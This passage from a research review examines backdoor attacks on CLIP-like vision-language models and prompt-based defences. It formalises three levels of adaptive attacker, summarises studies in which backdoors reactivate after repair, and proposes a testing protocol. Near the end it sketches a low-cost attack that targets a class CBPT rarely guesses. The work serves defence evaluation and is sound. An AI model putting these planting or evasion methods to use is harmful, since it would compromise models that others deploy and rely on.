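Both attacks may well be difficult for existing prompt defences to stop. RVPT moves features away from those of the unprompted model, but if BadBone's backdoor is dormant without a prompt, this gives no protection. RVPT's clean loss could also activate the backdoor, just as ordinary prompt training does.

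BadCLIP++ trains its trigger to remove traces of the true class from an image's features by drawing all triggered images towards one point near the target class. This poses a different problem, especially for text prompts such as CBPT's, which rely on those traces. A visual prompt could still act earlier, before the encoder has merged the images' features.

Cleaning the image may be more promising against a small visible patch, because it does not depend on how hard the backdoor is to remove from the weights. CLIPGuard, from *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, kept the ASR of a physical patch attack between 3.15% and 5.07% as the share of poisoned training data rose from 5% to 20%. Without the defence, the ASR approached 99.90%. It is unclear whether CLIPGuard would also find the QR-like pattern used by BadCLIP++.

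## Testing a prompt defence against an adaptive attacker

The published tests of RVPT and CBPT used only attacks that were not designed to counter defensive prompts. An adaptive attacker can plan for such a prompt before the defender trains it or respond to it afterwards. The two cases pose different problems for the attacker and need separate tests.

### Three levels of attacker

Let θ be the model's weights and t the settings of the trigger, so that B_t(x) is an image carrying it. Let A be the defender's training procedure. It produces the prompt p = A(θ, D, r) from the weights, the defender's images D and a random seed r. The attacker cares about two losses:

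L_clean(θ, p) = average of −log P(y | x; θ, p)

L_target(θ, t, p) = average of −log P(c | B_t(x); θ, p)

A *level 1* attacker uses a published attack and ignores the prompt:

min over θ, t of L_clean(θ, no prompt) + λ · L_target(θ, t, no prompt)

Someone who can only poison data controls θ indirectly, through the poisoned examples.

A *level 2* attacker anticipates prompt training while planting the backdoor:

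min over θ, t of the average over D′, r′ of [L_clean(θ, p) + λ · L_target(θ, t, p)], where p = A(θ, D′, r′)

This attacker knows the prompt's form and training losses, but not the defender's images or seed. The attacker therefore simulates the defence on similar images D′ with several seeds r′. BadBone works this way, but Yang and colleagues simulated only ordinary prompt training. An attacker who expected RVPT would have to include its repelling loss in the simulation.

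A *level 3* attacker waits until the prompt is final and then changes only the trigger:

min over t′ in S of L_target(θ, t′, p), with θ and p fixed

The set S limits how far the new trigger t′ may differ from the old one, and the same t′ must work on every image. An attacker who has a copy of the prompt can compute gradients through it and does not need D or r. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to search by trial and error. An attacker with neither the prompt nor the outputs can train several substitute prompts on similar images, with different seeds, and look for a trigger that works on all of them.

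A malicious supplier could also combine levels 2 and 3, first planting a backdoor that resists prompting and later adjusting its trigger.

### What a frozen model keeps

Removing a prompt from a frozen model restores the original model exactly. Removing RVPT therefore returns BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) to 99.83%. Removing CBPT's text prompts from a ResNet-50 returns it to 98.81%, the undefended rate that Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) give in *Neural Antidote*.

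A prompt can go missing in normal use. A colleague may load the model for a new task and train an ordinary prompt, which leaves nearly all of BadCLIP's backdoor working. A captioning program may call the image encoder directly and bypass a text prompt. A tester should run both cases, and can also remove the prompt gradually by deleting one layer's tokens at a time or shrinking the prompt vectors towards zero. If the ASR jumps after a small change, the defence only works when the prompt is almost intact.

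Studies since 2024 have found that repairing a model's weights often leaves much of the backdoor in place too.

### Backdoors that return after a defence

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, began by measuring how much of a backdoor remained inside repaired models. They took the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor and compared their activations on triggered images across models:

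backdoor existence coefficient = average over layers of (S_defended − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_defended is the similarity between the defended model and the original backdoored one, and S_clean is the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. A score of 0 means the defended model behaves like a clean model on these neurons, and 1 means it behaves like the backdoored model. The score stayed high for several defences that had cut the ASR almost to zero.

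They then ran a level 3 attack, changing each pixel of the triggered image by up to 5% of the full range. They used 1,000 triggered images to search for a single change to apply to all of them. Across six defences and seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the mean ASR from 17.0% to 93.9%, or to 59.9% when the attacker could only query the model. On CLIP, the mean ASR over four attacks after CleanCLIP rose from 26.84% to 80.46%. It still reached 70.19% when they computed the change without access to the CleanCLIP model.

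Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by about 82 percentage points for a leading defence that prunes neurons and by about 85 for another that fine-tunes. Clean models and models repaired using the real trigger with correct labels did not acquire the backdoor from the same training. On a ResNet-18, the mean ASR of the models repaired with the real trigger rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%.

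To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored one. Models repaired with the usual defences had regained an ASR above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. The models repaired with the real trigger stayed at 2% or below until that share passed 80%. Shrinking a prompt step by step, as suggested above, is a similar test for a frozen model.

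Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated both of Min and colleagues' tests, one using retraining and the other using queries, on more defences and ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). The table gives mean attack success rates (ASRs) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | After the defence | After retraining | After the query-based attack |
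|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| ANP (prunes neurons) | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| SAU (adversarial training) | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| PAM (Min and colleagues' own defence) | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
| BI-BAU (Zhu and colleagues' defence) | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Repair with the real trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

SAU had the lowest ASR of the four older defences before retraining and the highest after it, so a low initial ASR is a poor guide to how long the repair will last. PAM also did much worse here than in Min and colleagues' own tests, where its mean ASR after retraining was below 8% in every setting. Even the repair with the real trigger failed in one case, when retraining raised the ASR to 70.80% for Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers.

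The same pattern appears in larger models. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a purified adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a large model) from 0% to 100%. The base model and a benign adapter stayed at 0% after the same training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a defence that slows this relearning, while models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples.

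All of these defences change weights, and none of the studies tests a defensive prompt. To adapt the retraining test, one could freeze the model and continue training the prompt on a few triggered images labelled as the target class. The test needs a clean model for comparison, because a prompt trained on enough poisoned images can create a backdoor even in a clean model, as Huang and colleagues' malicious borders did. If it takes five such images to make the trigger work on the defended model and 500 on the clean one, the difference is evidence that the original backdoor survived.

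### Telling a surviving backdoor from an adversarial patch

A level 3 search can succeed without using the backdoor, because an optimised patch or pattern can also fool a clean model. Zhu and colleagues (2024) checked for this by also running their search on clean models.

| Model and images | Full access: clean | Full access: defended | Queries only: clean | Queries only: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
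| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Mean | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

On average, the full-access search did 17.6 points better on defended models than on clean ones. The surviving backdoor helped the attacker, but the search could also reach most of the 79.31% on a model that never had one. With query access alone on CIFAR-10, the advantage was only three points. This comparison did not include CLIP, so ordinary adversarial perturbation may also account for much of the 80.46% after CleanCLIP.

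As a further control, the tester should apply the defence to a clean model, because training the prompt may change how easily a patch fools the model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the patch search reaches a success rate of 40% on a clean model, 55% on the same model with a defensive prompt, and 80% on a backdoored model with one. The surviving backdoor then accounts for at most 25 points, not the 40 that the tester would get by comparing with the clean model without a prompt. All three searches should use the same target class, pixel limit, images and number of steps.

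Min and colleagues added a similar safeguard to their query-based attack. The first version also worked on clean models, so they penalised changes that altered the predictions of a model repaired with the real trigger. The final version still raised the ASR of repaired models by an average of 66.13 points, but had little effect on clean models or on images without the original trigger. This difference is better evidence that a backdoor survived than a high ASR alone.

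The features can also help. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimate the direction in which the original trigger moves them:

d = (mean triggered features − mean clean features) / length of that difference

They then searched for a new perturbation for each image that would make the model predict the target class and also move the features along d. Two defences had cut the original trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 7% to 21%, but the new perturbations succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

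The experimental design makes this result less conclusive. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32/255, which is enough for ordinary targeted attacks to succeed on many models, and the main experiments tested clean models only with the original trigger. The search also rewarded movement along d, so finding such movement afterwards proves little. A better test would search without that reward and then measure movement along d.

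Unlike perturbation resistivity, the direction d doesn't change when a prompt adds the same constant to every image's features. In the earlier example, adding (0, 0, 10) raised the resistivity to 0.98 without stopping the trigger. But (1, 2, 10) − (1, 0, 10) is still (0, 2, 0), so d would show that the trigger still pushes images towards "banana".

An attacker who must use one change for every image also has more reason to use the shared shortcut. When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted search separately for each image, the backdoor's target was among the classes the search reached least often, because each image crossed its own nearest boundary. By contrast, InverTune's universal perturbation sent nearly all images to BadCLIP's target.

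### What earlier adaptive tests got wrong

Researchers working on adversarial perturbations had the same difficulties earlier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they studied. Nearly all of these defences had already been tested against an adaptive attack.

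Evaluations often optimised the wrong objective. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score of any wrong class, which can raise all the scores together and leave the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and tried to raise its score above the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. An attack on RVPT could fail similarly if it tried to lower the model's resistivity, because features can move a long way without reaching the target class. The attack should instead raise the target description's similarity above that of every other description.

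Tramèr and colleagues also recommend attacking the whole defence. For a visual prompt, that means computing gradients with the prompt in place, as Eskandar and colleagues did when they showed that the apparent robustness of ordinary adversarially trained prompts was false. If a defence involves randomness, the attack must account for all of it. A finished prompt is usually fixed, so randomness mainly matters for the level 2 attacker, who has to plan for many possible seeds.

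They advise against using their attacks as a standard test, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops one particular attack. Even the automated AutoAttack suite only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. They also tested 16 defences themselves, and only one kept both a low attack success rate and useful accuracy on ImageNet. That defence filters the data before training.

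Their results also show that testing only the hardest attacks can miss failures on simple ones. One defence left the simple BadNets patch with an ASR of 93.8%. They therefore recommend testing simple, difficult and adaptive attacks, and reporting running times and the defence's effect on models without a backdoor.

### A protocol for prompt defences

The following protocol adapts these lessons to a frozen model with a defensive prompt.

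1. **Plant each backdoor several times.** Use at least five training seeds and three target classes per attack, and fine-tune clean control models on the same data without the poison.
2. **Vary how the trigger works.** Include a patch, a faint whole-image pattern, WaNet with its noise mode, an image-specific trigger and an optimised one such as BadCLIP++.
3. **Choose the defence's settings before measuring the ASR.** A real defender has no triggered images with which to tune the prompt's length or the weight of each loss.
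4. **Give rival defences equal resources.** Report what each achieves with the same images and computing time, as well as with its own preferred set-up.
5. **Measure the ASR, clean accuracy and poisoned accuracy.** Exclude target-class images from the ASR, and give clean accuracy for each class.
6. **Run all three levels of attack.** Simulate the actual defence at level 2, and at level 3 repeat the search on clean models with the same prompt defence.
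7. **Remove, replace and bypass the prompt.** Measure the ASR each time.
8. **Report the worst case beside the mean.** Include running times and the number of attempts the attacker made.

The second step should also include triggers that occur naturally. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) find patterns already common in ordinary images and relabel some images that contain them. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to other images. The backdoor's ASR stayed above 96% even after *distillation*, which trains a new model to copy the old one's answers on clean images. Ordinary prompt training might do better, because the defender has true labels for images that contain the pattern. But RVPT might preserve the pattern's features if they help to classify clean images.

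Equal resources matter because purification depends heavily on suitable clean data, as *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) concludes. Zhang and colleagues gave CleanCLIP far more data than RVPT, but only RVPT's data came from the test task. Turning RVPT's labels into captions such as "a photo of a dog" would be a simple way to run both defences on the same images.

Measuring accuracy for each class can reveal damage that the average does not show. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that removing a backdoor can harm the target class in particular. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a defence that made the model misclassify every banana would lower overall clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

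Prompts train quickly enough to make repeated tests manageable. Six attacks, with five poisoned models for each attack and three prompt seeds for each model, would require training 90 prompts. At RVPT's 45 minutes per prompt, that would take about 68 hours on one graphics card, plus the time needed to plant the backdoors and run the adaptive attacks.

### What the numbers can support

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class, which leaves 49,950 after the tester excludes the target class. An ASR of 2.76% on those images is about 1,379 successes. The standard error is

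√(0.0276 × 0.9724 / 49,950) ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 2.9%. This is a precise estimate for one poisoned model with one trained prompt. It says nothing about how the ASR would change if the attacker planted the backdoor again or the defender used another seed.

Suppose five poisoned models had attack success rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 30% after the same defence. The mean would be 7.6%, well above four of the results and far below the fifth. A researcher who trained only one model would have an 80% chance of missing the failure. Testing that model on more images would not reveal it, because the variation is between models.

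The number of attacks sets another limit. Suppose a defence survives n attacks drawn at random from some population, and let q be the share of that population that would defeat it. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on q at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 39% for the six attacks that RVPT survived and 35% for CBPT's seven. Reducing the bound to 10% would take 29 attacks without a failure, and 5% would take 59.

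Even these bounds are too generous, because published attacks are not a random sample. Several are variations on the same idea, and researchers usually test the well-known ones. An adaptive attacker also chooses the attack most likely to work, so a high share of failed attacks is little assurance that the defence will hold.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If one run of a level 3 search has a 10% chance of finding a working trigger, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A tester who reports the average run would make the defence look much safer than it is.

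### How the published defences measure up

The table compares the protocol with the experiments on two prompts that suppress a backdoor (RVPT and CBPT) and two methods that detect one (*CLIP-Inspector* and BProm, by Huang and colleagues). "No" means the main experiments did not include the test.

| Test | RVPT | CBPT | *CLIP-Inspector* | BProm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Six | Seven | Four, on ten datasets | Four to eight per task |
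| Target classes | One per dataset | One per model | One per model | One to three per model |
| Clean models | Clean CLIP as a reference for accuracy | No | Ten | 30 |
| Repeated poisoned models | No, one result per attack | No, one result per attack | One model per attack and dataset | 30 backdoored suspects |
| Main measures | ASR, clean and poisoned accuracy | ASR and clean accuracy | Detection, then ASR and clean accuracy after repair | Detection |
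| Worst published result | ASR of 2.76% (BadCLIP) | ASR of 0.97% (SIG) | Missed two of 40 backdoored models | No better than chance in one setting |
| Level 2 attacker | No | No | One strategy | None optimised against it |
| Level 3 attacker | No | No | No | Does not apply |
| BadCLIP's ASR without the prompt | 99.83% | 98.81% | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row does not apply to *CLIP-Inspector* because the backdoor it looks for is usually in the prompt network, so discarding that network removes the backdoor.

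The choice of target class deserves more attention than it has received in work on the two suppressing defences. To build its stand-in triggers, CBPT uses the wrong class with the most similar description as the guessed target for each clean image. With 16 images per class, the most that Kong and colleagues tested, ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 16,000 guesses, an average of 16 per class. A class that resembles few others might receive hardly any. An attacker could look for such a class using only a clean CLIP and some ordinary photographs, then plant a standard backdoor with it as the target. This level 2 attack would need little computation because it does not require simulating any prompt training.
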